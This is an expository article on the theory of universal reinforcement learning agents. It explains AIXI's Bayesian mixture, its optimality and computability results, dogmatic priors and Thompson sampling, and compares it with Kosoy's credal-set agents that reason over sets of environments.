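# Decision rules for agents that reason over sets of environments, compared with AIXI

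## Why would an agent need models that leave things open?

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical model of how an ideal learning agent with unlimited computing power should act in a world it does not know. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that earn the most reward on average. Each environment is a complete description that fixes the probability of everything the agent might see next, whatever the agent does.

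Other agents use models that rule some things out and leave the rest open, so many environments fit the same model. Such an agent has no single average to maximise and needs another rule for choosing actions. Researchers turned to these models because of a difficulty in AIXI's assumptions, which is easiest to see from how AIXI is constructed.

### Actions, percepts and value

The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, made up of an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far, a₁e₁a₂e₂…. A policy gives the agent's next action for every history, possibly at random. An environment gives the probability of each next percept for every history and action. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement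 Learning*, assumes that the sets of actions and percepts are finite and that rewards lie between 0 and 1, which guarantees that a best policy exists in every environment.

The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* uses the example of a bird that steps on one of three levers and gets either seeds or nothing. In the simplest environment, each lever has its own constant chance of delivering seeds. But the definition of an environment also allows that chance to depend on the whole history. For example, a lever might always deliver seeds if the bird last stepped on a different lever, and half the time otherwise. The definition also doesn't guarantee that the bird can recover from a mistake.

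The expression ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) denotes the probability that environment ν produces the percepts e₁ to eₜ when the agent takes the actions a₁ to aₜ. This probability is the product of the one-step probabilities. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) explicitly states the one restriction on such functions, which is that a percept cannot depend on the agent's future actions.

Over an endless future the sum of rewards can be infinite, so each step gets a discount weight γₜ, and these weights have a finite sum. The value of a policy π in an environment ν is then

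V(π, ν) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …] / (γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

where E is the average over all the histories that π and ν can generate together, each weighted by its probability. The value lies between 0 and 1. If the weights shrink by a tenth at every step, a little over half of the total falls on the first seven steps, so a bird with these weights cares about the near future without ignoring the rest. For a bird that knows its environment, the problem is now one of calculation, since the best policy is the one with the highest V.

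### The universal mixture and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can start from a list of candidates and give each a positive weight w(ν), with the weights adding up to 1. The weighted average is a Bayesian mixture:

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Suppose the bird has two candidate environments. A lever delivers seeds with probability 0.8 in the first, which has weight 0.4, and with probability 0.2 in the second, which has weight 0.6. The mixture ξ gives seeds a probability of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. If seeds come, the weight of the first environment rises to 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73, and the probability of seeds on the next try rises to about 0.64. This is updating by Bayes' rule, and it needs no separate learning procedure because the conditional probabilities of ξ already include it. The mixture is itself an environment, so V(π, ξ) is defined, and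 a Bayesian agent follows the policy that maximises it.

AIXI is the Bayesian agent with the longest list anyone knows how to write down. Its weights come from K, the Kolmogorov complexity. Choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. The environments on AIXI's list all have a number in a systematic enumeration, and K(ν) is the complexity of the number that belongs to ν. AIXI gives ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so each extra bit halves the weight, and an environment that takes ten more bits to specify counts for about a thousandth as much. These weights may add up to less than 1, which does not affect the choice of policy. With them, the mixture becomes the universal mixture, and AIXI fits in one line:

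AIXI = arg max_π V(π, ξ), where ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

Here "arg max" means the policy with the highest value. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the same idea in full for an agent with a finite lifetime and no discounting. The formula alternates between maximising over an action and averaging over the percept that follows, because the agent sees each percept before choosing its next action. It also sums over programs directly, weighting each by 2 to the power of minus its length. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from this sum once their output contradicts the history.

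The list contains every lower semicomputable environment. A function is lower semicomputable if some algorithm produces a rising sequence of estimates that converges to its value from below, even if there is no way to tell how close each estimate is. A standard example is the probability that a randomly generated program halts. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and add each program's probability to the estimate when that program halts. The estimate never goes down, but nobody can tell how much is still missing, since a program that has run for a billion steps may halt at the next one.

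An agent that uses a universal mixture cannot, in practice, admit only environments with proper probabilities, as Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. An algorithm can list all the programs that generate percepts, but no algorithm can pick out the ones that will keep generating them forever. The mixture therefore has to include the programs that stop.

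As a result, the mixture is only a semimeasure. Under a probability distribution, the probabilities of all the ways a history can continue add up to the probability of the history, but under a semimeasure they may add up to less. For example, suppose two programs remain with equal weight after some history. One predicts seeds with probability one, and the other is stuck in a loop with no further output. The mixture then gives seeds a probability of one half and "no seeds" a probability of zero, leaving the other half unassigned.

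AIXI's value formula treats the missing half of the probability as if the interaction had ended, with no reward from then on. In a small example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can take a reward of 1 at every step, or try for a reward of 2 with an even chance each time that everything stops instead. With discount weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the cautious policy is worth 1 and the greedy one 2/3. This is sensible if the environment really can kill the agent, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability generally corresponds to a chance of death. They think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance, to which the agent attaches no probabilities. On that interpretation, AIXI's belief already leaves something open, though only by accident of its construction.

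### Is the true environment on the list?

A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) assumes realizability for AIXI by assuming that the environment comes from a computable probability distribution, and it assumes nothing else about the world. The assumption matters because a Bayesian agent cannot add a missing hypothesis by updating on evidence. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence.

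Leike considers the assumption weak, with good reason. Most, if not all, problems in artificial intelligence fit the computable setting. Current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable, and a physical system of finite volume and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. This is about as good a case as one could hope for that our universe has a computable description.

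The laws of a universe might fit into a short program, but that helps an agent inside the universe less than one outside it. In Hutter's 2003 construction, the agent and the environment are separate machines that exchange symbols on shared tapes, and neither can access the other's working memory. Leike calls this the dualistic model and concedes that real agents are part of their environment, which also does their computing. A real agent is therefore smaller than its world. To get predictions from the short program, the agent would have to run it, and the program describes the agent's own hardware and everything around it. If the agent can't run the program, it is of little help in choosing an action.

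Other agents cause a sharper problem, because AIXI's mixture contains no environment with a second AIXI in it. AIXI is uncomputable. In 2012 Hutter described its actions as limit-computable, meaning that some algorithm's successive guesses would eventually settle on the right action, although nobody could know when they had settled. Leike's thesis corrects this. Only approximations that come within some margin of the best value are limit-computable, and AIXI itself is not. Every environment in the mixture is lower semicomputable, so AIXI is harder to compute than any of its own hypotheses. Two AIXIs that met would each have to treat the other as something simpler than it is.

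The problem remains even when computing power is finite. Suppose an agent averages over all the environments that a program can compute within a million steps. The averaging itself takes far more than a million steps, so environments that contain an equally powerful agent are not among those it considers. Game theorists say that an agent's belief has a grain of truth when it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do. Agents of AIXI's type have trouble meeting this condition when the other players are as powerful as they are.

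A Bayesian agent may still do well when the true environment is not among its hypotheses, since one of them may be close enough for good predictions. Leike also cites an argument by Ryabko (2011) that the realizable and nonrealizable cases coincide for certain problems. In general, though, the nonrealizable case is harder, and a proof that assumes the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses does not apply when it is missing.

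### Constraints without probabilities

People often handle systems that are too complicated for them by relying on a few facts they trust. Suppose a village has two bakeries whose owners have agreed that exactly one of them opens each Monday. A newcomer knows about the agreement but not how the owners decide whose turn it is. A complete model would have to add an assumption about this, perhaps that they alternate or toss a coin. The newcomer can instead rely only on the agreement, which fits every environment in which exactly one bakery opens each Monday, whatever the odds for either bakery.

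An incomplete model is a hypothesis that constrains the environment without fixing its probabilities. An agent can still act on one. Suppose a newcomer to a town knows that at least one of its two bakeries is open, but not how likely each is to be open. If she walks to the nearer bakery, and then to the other if the first is shut, she gets bread in every environment her model allows.

Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated risks with known odds from uncertainty without them. It differs from even odds, though the two are easy to confuse. A fair coin toss every Monday is a complete model, which implies that the same bakery will open ten Mondays in a row only about once in 500 such runs. The agreement between the owners doesn't imply any probability for such a streak.

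A Bayesian newcomer could spread a prior over all the ways the owners might take turns, and she would soon learn the right one if it were on her list. But the owners may be as clever as she is, and they may decide by guessing what she will do. In that case, any list she can work with may leave out their method, even though the agreement still holds. Incomplete models are attractive to an agent in a world too big for it mainly because a very simple constraint can hold in a very complicated environment, and the agent can rely on the constraint without simulating what produces it. Wyeth and Hutter describe imprecise probability, the field that studies such models, as a way to avoid assuming that the hypothesis class contains the truth.

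This approach still assumes that at least one constraint on the agent's list is both true of the world and informative. The constraint has to be informative because a model that allows every environment is always true but useless. The agent can still use probabilities by holding several incomplete models and putting ordinary weights on them. Mathematically, each incomplete model is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions.

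### Two ideas of Savage's

Under an incomplete model, a policy has one value for each environment in the set, so "maximise the expected value" no longer picks out a policy. One rule that can replace it comes from the American statistician Leonard Savage, which can be confusing because he is better known for defending expected utility.

That defence is in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage sets out axioms for a person's preferences among acts whose results depend on an unknown state of the world. He proves that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if she had a single probability distribution over the states and a utility for each result, and maximised expected utility. The axioms therefore exclude Knightian uncertainty. AIXI also maximises expected utility under a single distribution, but its probabilities come from the lengths of programs, not from anybody's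 preferences.

The other idea is from 1951, when Savage discussed Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. It is a rule for choosing without probabilities. The regret of a policy in an environment is the difference between the best value that any policy could achieve there and the value that this policy achieves:

Regret(π, ν) = max_π′ V(π′, ν) − V(π, ν)

Under the minimax regret rule, which Savage proposed in 1951, the agent finds each policy's largest regret over all the environments in the set and chooses the policy for which it is smallest. In the comparison with AIXI, a "Savage-style" agent is one that follows this rule. The rule can conflict with Savage's 1954 axioms because making a third policy available can reverse the choice between two others, which the axioms forbid.

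## What has been proved about AIXI, and where do the guarantees stop?

Most of the positive results about AIXI rest on a simple property of its mixture. Every environment on the list contributes to ξ, so for every environment μ on the list and every history

ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) ≥ w(μ) · μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ)

If μ is the true environment, the mixture assigns the actual percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ assigns them.

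### Predictions along the path taken

Suppose the true environment is deterministic and takes 100 bits to specify, so its weight in the mixture is 2^(−100). It assigns the actual percepts a probability of 1, so the mixture assigns them a probability of at least 2^(−100), however many percepts there are. This probability is the product of the mixture's one-step predictions. It at least halves each time the mixture assigns the actual next percept a probability of one half or less, so that can happen at most 100 times.

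For environments that involve chance, Hutter relies on a 1978 theorem by Ray Solomonoff, who had introduced the universal mixture for prediction. If each percept is a single bit, the theorem bounds the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true one, summed over all steps. The expected sum is at most about 0.35 × K(μ), plus a constant. Because the sum is finite, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

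The argument works for any policy, but the sum only includes percepts that follow actions the agent actually takes. Write V(π, ν | h) for the value of policy π in environment ν from history h onwards. If π is AIXI's own policy, then with probability one

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

as the history h grows. AIXI learns what its own policy is worth, but it may never learn what another policy would have earned. A bird that always steps on the left lever will predict that lever well and know no more about the right lever than it did at the start.

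This matters little when the agent only has to predict, because its actions don't affect what it sees. When actions matter, the same 100 bits give a much weaker guarantee. In one of Hutter's examples, exactly one of N actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. Any policy has to try the actions one at a time, so in the worst case it makes N − 1 mistakes. Specifying the right action takes about log₂ N bits, so the number of mistakes can grow like 2^K(μ). With 20 bits, a predictor makes about 20 serious errors, while an agent may need a million attempts. Hutter concludes that no useful bound for agents can depend on K(μ) alone.

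### In what sense is AIXI optimal?

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved in 2002 that a Bayesian agent has this property for any class and any positive weights. The proof takes one step. The value of a policy in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

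V(π, ξ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · V(π, ν)

No policy can do at least as well as the Bayesian policy in every environment and better in at least one, because it would then have a higher average, and the Bayesian policy already has the highest.

The same equation gives a stronger property, which Hutter calls balanced Pareto optimality. Another policy may beat the Bayesian one in some environments, but its weighted gains there cannot exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. With AIXI's weights, a policy that loses 0.0001 in only one environment could gain up to about 0.1 in an environment ten bits more complex, but less than 0.0001 in any simpler one.

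In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed this weighted average as a measure of intelligence. A policy's Legg-Hutter intelligence is its value in the universal mixture, V(π, ξ), which is high for a policy that gets high reward in many environments, especially simple ones. AIXI has the highest possible score only because the measure is the quantity that AIXI maximises.

Hutter's 2002 paper also contains a result with more substance. Call a policy self-optimizing in a class if its value converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class, although it isn't told which one it is in. Hutter proved that if any self-optimizing policy exists for a class, then the Bayesian agent for that class is self-optimizing too. Suppose some policy falls short of the best value by D(ν) in each environment ν. The Bayesian agent has the highest weighted average value, so its weighted average shortfall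 is at most Σ_ν w(ν)D(ν). The true environment's part of that average can't be larger than the whole, and therefore

shortfall of the Bayesian agent in μ ≤ (1/w(μ)) · Σ_ν w(ν)D(ν)

If two environments are equally likely and some policy falls short of optimal by 0.01 in each, the Bayesian agent falls short by at most 0.02 in the true one. If that policy's shortfalls go to zero, so does the Bayesian agent's.

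Hutter applies the theorem to Markov decision processes, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and the current action. He requires them to be ergodic, which here means that some policy visits every state infinitely often. One self-optimizing policy for m steps acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the environment from those steps, and then follows the best policy for that estimate. Its average reward comes within about m^(−1/3) of the best.

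With discounting, the theorem applies only to an agent that looks further ahead as it ages. Discount weights of 1/t² have this effect, but with weights that shrink by a tenth at every step, the agent always gives the distant future too little weight to justify the exploration. The theorem also assumes a Bayesian agent whose list of possible environments contains only ergodic processes. AIXI's list is far longer, and no self-optimizing policy exists for it.

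### Heaven and hell

Hutter's 2003 paper shows why with two environments and two actions, 0 and 1. In environment μ₀, an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step if its first action is 0, and never gets a reward if its first action is 1. In μ₁ the rewards are reversed. Later actions make no difference in either environment.

An agent that knows which of the two environments it is in gets the full value of 1. Without that knowledge, it must choose before seeing any evidence, and whichever action it picks leads to permanent zero reward in one of them. Tossing a coin gives an expected value of one half in each, and no policy can guarantee more. Both environments are computable, so both are in the class AIXI considers.

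The first action here is a trap, meaning that its bad consequences can never be undone. Since every agent fails in this case, the failure is hardly a flaw specific to AIXI, and Hutter suggested a gentler test that compares the agent's choices with the best choices available on the history it has produced. The wrong first action then counts as one mistake instead of a lifetime of lost rewards. Hutter claimed, without a proof, that AIXI passes this kind of test in every relevant problem, though he allowed that there might be strange exceptions.

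### Why AIXI stops exploring

Asymptotic optimality is a precise version of such a test. A policy π is asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment μ of the class,

max_π′ V(π′, μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) → 0

along the histories that π itself produces. Heaven and hell is no obstacle, because an agent in hell is already doing as well as anyone can there. Laurent Orseau nevertheless proved, in papers of 2010 and 2013, that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments.

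A Bayesian agent explores only as long as it expects exploring to increase its reward. Suppose the bird's left lever always gives a reward of one half. The right lever either never gives a reward, or gives nothing up to some unknown date and a reward of 1 on every step after that. The bird assigns probability one half to "never" and spreads the rest over all possible dates. Its discount weights shrink by a tenth at every step.

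The bird loses 0.05 in value if it tries the right lever and the lever doesn't work, and gains 0.5 if it finds that the lever works. It therefore has no reason to try unless it assigns a probability of at least one in eleven to the lever working now or later. Each failed attempt rules out all start dates up to that moment, so this probability would shrink towards zero if the bird kept trying. The bird therefore eventually stops trying the right lever. If the lever starts working after that, the bird will earn half of what it could have for the rest of its life, even though this environment was on its list from the beginning.

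A weaker version of the definition allows occasional bad stretches and requires only that the average shortfall over time approach zero. AIXI fails this condition too, but Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp satisfies it. BayesExp interrupts Bayesian behaviour with phases in which it seeks the most informative actions, regardless of reward.

### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI may not explore at all. AIXI's weights depend on the choice of universal computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. For prediction this choice matters little, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant, but they proved that no similar bound holds for AIXI.

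Take any computable policy π, for example "always do nothing", and a small number ε. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, ν pays zero reward forever. Now form a new mixture:

ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

ξ gives some weight to every environment on the list, so ξ′ does too, which makes ξ′ a legitimate universal mixture. Its weights add up to less than 1, which AIXI's definition allows.

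While the agent follows π, the environments ν and ξ make identical predictions, so their relative weights can change only if it departs from π. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. If the agent departs from π, it gets nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, so departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε). If following π is worth more than ε, the agent follows π. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that any departure leads to hell, and it will stick to a policy that earns only 2% of the maximum, even if departing would be safe.

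Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, worse than random guessing. An agent that cares only about its next reward still does well at this task, because the prospect of losing later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

With a dogmatic prior, AIXI's intelligence score under the ordinary mixture can be arbitrarily close to the lowest score of any policy. Changing the measure instead of AIXI can also lower its score. If the measure gives almost all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to heaven, AIXI scores almost 0 while other policies score almost 1. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", gets nearly the highest possible score under some universal mixture.

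Every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's class of environments, so Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing. If a rival did at least as well as a policy π in every environment and better in at least one, the two would have to choose different actions after some history. Leike and Hutter define an environment that produces exactly this history, then gives permanent reward for π's action and permanent zero for any other. A program for this environment only has to store one finite history and one action, so the environment is in AIXI's class even if π is uncomputable. The rival does worse than π there, so it does not dominate π.

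Leike and Hutter conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or depends on the choice of machine. One reply is that the machines behind dogmatic priors are unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree, but nobody has found a good definition of "natural". Dogmatic machines can pass an obvious test, which is that the chosen machine and an ordinary one can each run the other's programs with only a little extra code. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs just seven extra bits to run ordinary programs. The ordinary machine needs extra code mainly to describe the policy π, and the description is very short for a policy like "do nothing".

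In 2003, Hutter had offered another defence: AIXI is optimal by construction. On this view, maximising expected reward under a given prior is the right thing to do, and comparisons with an agent that knows the true environment only measure how much reward is lost by not knowing it. The position is consistent, and the dogmatic prior doesn't refute it. But it makes the quality of AIXI's behaviour depend entirely on the prior, so an AIXI that does nothing because its prior makes hell a likely result of acting still counts as optimal.

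The prediction theorem, meanwhile, is untouched. A dogmatic AIXI still learns to predict what its own policy earns, however little that is.

### What Thompson sampling restores

An agent can escape a bad prior if it sometimes acts on hypotheses it considers unlikely. In 1933, William Thompson suggested a way to do this when choosing between options with unknown chances of success. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues extended it to any countable class of environments in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016). The agent updates its weights by Bayes' rule, draws one environment at random according to those weights, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while before drawing again.

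"A while" means one effective horizon, the number of steps that covers all but a small fraction of the remaining discount weight. If each step's weight is 10% smaller than the last and the fraction is 1%, the horizon is 44 steps. In the theorem, this fraction shrinks to zero over time.

The method solves the bird's problem. Suppose the right lever has started working. The true environment keeps at least its original weight until the bird tries that lever, so each draw has at least a fixed chance of selecting that environment. Eventually the bird will draw it and step on the right lever.

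Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best value goes to zero in every environment of the class. The true environment keeps its weight, and the agent keeps drawing every other environment ρ that keeps its weight too. Each draw puts that environment's best policy to the test. In the long run ρ must therefore agree closely with the true environment μ about what both of their best policies earn. Writing π_μ and π_ρ for these two policies,

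V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ)

The inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. So even when the agent draws the wrong environment, it follows a policy nearly as good as the best one.

This guarantee gives no rate of convergence, and it holds only on average, not with certainty. If the right lever never works, the bird must still try it forever, though more and more rarely. Each time, it follows the policy for an environment that the first step has already contradicted, and it does so for a whole horizon. Leike and colleagues use a similar example to show that the gap need not converge to zero with probability one.

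Exploration can also lose a lot of reward in ordinary problems. In another of their examples, one known option always gives a reward of 1 − ε, and exactly one of n others gives 1 while the rest give nothing. For small ε, a Bayesian agent takes the known option and loses ε per step. Thompson sampling tries about half of the others before finding the better one. With n = 100 and ε = 0.01, the Bayesian agent loses 1 reward over 100 steps, compared with about 50 for Thompson sampling.

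An asymptotically optimal agent has to try every trap, because any of them might lead to high reward. After it falls into one, all its actions are equally bad, so it counts as optimal from then on. To rule this out, Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. This means that if an agent behaves as badly as possible and then switches to the best policy, the gap between the value it can get from then on and the value it could have got by behaving well from the start must vanish over time. Under this assumption and some conditions on the discounting, the agent's regret, measured in total undiscounted reward, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Leike notes in his thesis that no agent can have such a guarantee in environments with traps.

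### How uncomputable is AIXI?

Logicians rank uncomputable problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. The level called Δ₁ contains what ordinary programs can compute. Δ₂ contains what a program could compute if it were also told whether any given ordinary program halts, which is the same as what is limit-computable. Δ₃ contains what a program could compute if it were told the same about programs at Δ₂, and so on.

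The limit-computable approximations to AIXI are therefore at Δ₂, and *On the Computability of AIXI* places the exact agent at Δ₃ or below. The exact agent is harder to compute because it must recognise when two actions have exactly the same value, and successive estimates of those values may never settle whether a tiny difference is real.

These levels apply to the value formula that counts every reward received, even if the environment later stops producing percepts. Hutter's older formula counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives a reward of 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward, an agent using the older formula picks the second action. The older formula also raises the bounds to Δ₄ for the exact agent and Δ₃ for the approximate one, and with it, for some universal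 computers, even the approximate agent is not limit-computable.

With either formula, AIXI is uncomputable whatever universal computer one starts from. The proof is by contradiction. If AIXI were computable, so would be an environment that calculates AIXI's next action at every step and gives no reward as long as the agent takes that action, but gives a reward of 1 at every step forever once the agent does anything else. This environment would therefore have some positive weight w on AIXI's list. By the prediction theorem, the reward AIXI expects from its own policy would fall close to zero, eventually below w, while departing from the policy would be worth at least w. AIXI would then depart from its policy, which is impossible because the policy is by definition what AIXI does.

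### When the true environment is not on the list

If the true environment is missing from AIXI's set of environments, its weight is zero. The inequality at the start of this section then shows only that a probability is at least zero, and the proof of self-optimization would require dividing by zero. AIXI is still Pareto optimal and still has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence, because neither property depends on the true environment. For the same reason, neither implies anything about how well AIXI performs in that environment.

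AIXI certainly fails in at least one environment off the list, the adversary from the last proof. That adversary is still well defined when AIXI is uncomputable, but it can't be on the list, because the contradiction would return. It gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, so AIXI gets nothing forever, while one different action would have brought a reward of 1 at every later step. AIXI's percepts are the same as in a plain hell, an environment on the list where no action is ever rewarded. It therefore becomes ever more certain, correctly, that it will get nothing, which shows that accurate predictions are no evidence that an agent is acting well.

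The adversarial environment shows that no guarantee can cover every environment outside AIXI's hypothesis class. Because it is designed specifically against AIXI, it doesn't show that AIXI does badly in most of them. *On the Computability of AIXI* remarks, without proof, that Bayesian agents typically function well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses.

Part of the guarantee still holds for prediction. The mixture assigns the percepts at least w(ν) times the probability that any listed environment ν assigns them, whatever their source. So if some ν on the list predicts the percepts well, the mixture will predict them nearly as well in the long run, even though ν is not the true environment. No such bound follows for rewards, because ν may match the true environment on every action AIXI takes and be wrong about all the others.

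## How can a set of environments serve as one model?

To treat all the environments that fit the bakery owners' agreement as one hypothesis, an agent must be able to get numbers from a set and combine one set with another. The methods for doing both come from the theory of imprecise probability. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and the statistician Peter Walley with the general theory.

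### Credal sets and lower expectations

Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and an observer knows only that at most 25 are red. Her model is the set of all distributions in which the chance of drawing red lies between 0 and 1/4.

A credal set must contain at least one distribution, and it must be convex and closed. Convex means that it includes every weighted average of its members. If the observer might be facing either of two urns, somebody could have tossed a coin to choose between them, so the average of the two distributions is also possible. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so "at most a quarter" defines a closed set, but "less than a quarter" does not because it excludes exactly a quarter.

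The lower expectation of a quantity f under a credal set Φ is the smallest expected value that any member gives:

E_Φ[f] = min_{μ ∈ Φ} E_μ[f]

The lower expectation of a credal set is the minimum expected value over its distributions, and the set has to be closed to guarantee that this minimum exists. Suppose an observer knows only that a ball is either black or red, and that the probability of black is at least 3/4. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is black has a lower expectation of 3/4, and a bet that pays 1 if it is red has a lower expectation of 0. These add up to less than 1 because the observer does not know how to divide the remaining quarter of the probability between the two colours. If a credal set contains only one distribution, its lower expectation is the ordinary expected value, so a complete model is a special case of a credal set.

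Adding weighted averages of a set's environments to the set never changes a lower expectation, because an average cannot be smaller than the smallest number in it. A policy's largest regret doesn't change either. An agent therefore needs to store only the set's corners, if there are finitely many. The small working agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) stores the corners and some extra numbers that it needs for updating.

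### Two bits

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, used credal sets to define a counterpart of AIXI. Her simplest incomplete model describes a sequence of two bits and requires only that they differ.

A distribution over the sequences 00, 01, 10 and 11 consists of four probabilities that add up to 1. All such distributions form a tetrahedron. At each corner one sequence is certain, and the centre represents two fair coin tosses. In Kosoy's model, P(00) and P(11) are zero, and P(01) can take any value from 0 to 1, with P(10) making up the rest. The model is therefore the edge that joins the corners for 01 and 10.

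A bet that the bits differ has a lower expectation of 1 under this model. A bet that the first bit is 0 has a lower expectation of 0, and so does a bet that it is 1. A Bayesian agent with the same information would have to choose a single point on the edge. If it chose the midpoint, it would value each of the last two bets at one half.

### Mixing models by weight

An agent that is unsure which of two incomplete models to use can give them weights p and 1 − p. The mixture contains the weighted average of every pair of members, one from each model:

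pΦ + (1 − p)Ψ = { pμ + (1 − p)ν : μ ∈ Φ, ν ∈ Ψ }

Suppose Φ is the edge, Ψ contains only the distribution for two fair coin tosses, and each model has weight one half. The fair coins contribute 1/8 to the probability of every sequence. The edge contributes another 1/2, split in any way between 01 and 10. P(01) can therefore be anything from 1/8 to 5/8, while P(00) is exactly 1/8. The mixture is a line segment inside the tetrahedron, parallel to the original edge and half as long. The weights turn uncertainty about which model to use into ordinary probabilities, but they don't determine how Φ splits its probability between 01 and 10.

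Lower expectations combine in the same proportions as the models:

E_{pΦ + (1 − p)Ψ}[f] = p · E_Φ[f] + (1 − p) · E_Ψ[f]

This holds because the worst member of Φ and the worst member of Ψ always form one of the pairs. The lower expectation of a bet that the bits differ is 1 under the edge and 1/2 under the fair coins, so it is 3/4 under the mixture.

If an agent has no idea how likely each model is, it can pool the members of both sets without weights, which Aryal and colleagues call a Knightian mixture. The mixture's lower expectation is the smaller of the two models' lower expectations. It falls from 3/4 to 1/2 for the bet that the bits differ, and from 1/8 to 0 for a bet on 01. P(00) can now be anything from 0 to 1/4.

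### Programs with an oracle

Kosoy uses programs to get sets of environments instead of sets of bit sequences. An ordinary program here reads the history and an endless supply of fair coin tosses, then prints the next percept. It defines a single environment, in which the probability of a percept is the chance that the program prints it.

For an incomplete model, the program can also look up entries in an oracle, which here is an endless table of zeros and ones. Kosoy describes these entries as "Knightian coin flips", since they are bits like the coin tosses, but the agent assigns no probabilities to them. The program must print a percept with probability 1 whatever the table contains. With a particular table K, the program M defines one environment, μ_K. Taken over all tables, it defines the set

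Φ_M = { E_{K∼ξ}[μ_K] : ξ is any probability distribution over tables }

where the average over ξ makes the set convex.

The program for the two-bit model reads one entry, prints it, and then prints the opposite bit. The program for the half-and-half mixture starts with a coin toss. On heads it does the same as the first program, and on tails it prints the results of two more tosses.

The table has a separate entry for every possible history. A program for the bakeries can look up the entry for the history so far, then open the nearer bakery if the entry is 1 and the other if it is 0. This program is a few lines long, but its set includes environments whose owners alternate, toss coins or follow a rule that no program could compute. A table could even list the action AIXI would take after every history. A short program with an oracle can therefore be true of a world that contains AIXI, although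 no environment on AIXI's own list contains AIXI.

Another short program simply prints whatever the table contains, which gives the useless model that allows every environment.

### The universal incomplete prior

Kosoy combines all these programs into a universal incomplete prior. If program x is |x| bits long and defines the set Φ_x, the prior is

Φ = { Σ_x ζ(x) · μ_x : μ_x ∈ Φ_x for every x }, where ζ(x) = 2^(−|x|) / Σ_y 2^(−|y|)

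Each member of the prior is a weighted average of environments, one from each program's set, with weights ζ(x). The average is over the probabilities of whole percept sequences, as in AIXI's mixture.

| | AIXI's universal mixture | Universal incomplete prior |
|---|---|---|
| One hypothesis | a lower semicomputable environment | a program with coin tosses and an oracle |
| What it defines | one environment | a set of environments |
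| Its weight | 2^(−K(ν)) | 2^(−length), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1 |
| Programs that may stop printing | on the list | not on the list |
| The result | one semimeasure | a convex set of environments with proper probabilities |

Kosoy's weights and AIXI's are more similar than they seem. Kosoy assigns weights to programs, so a constraint that several programs express gets the sum of their weights, while AIXI counts only the shortest description of each number on its list. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* applies an approach like Kosoy's to ordinary prediction, weighting each hypothesis by the chance of sampling it at random. Both Kosoy's weights and AIXI's depend on the choice of universal machine.

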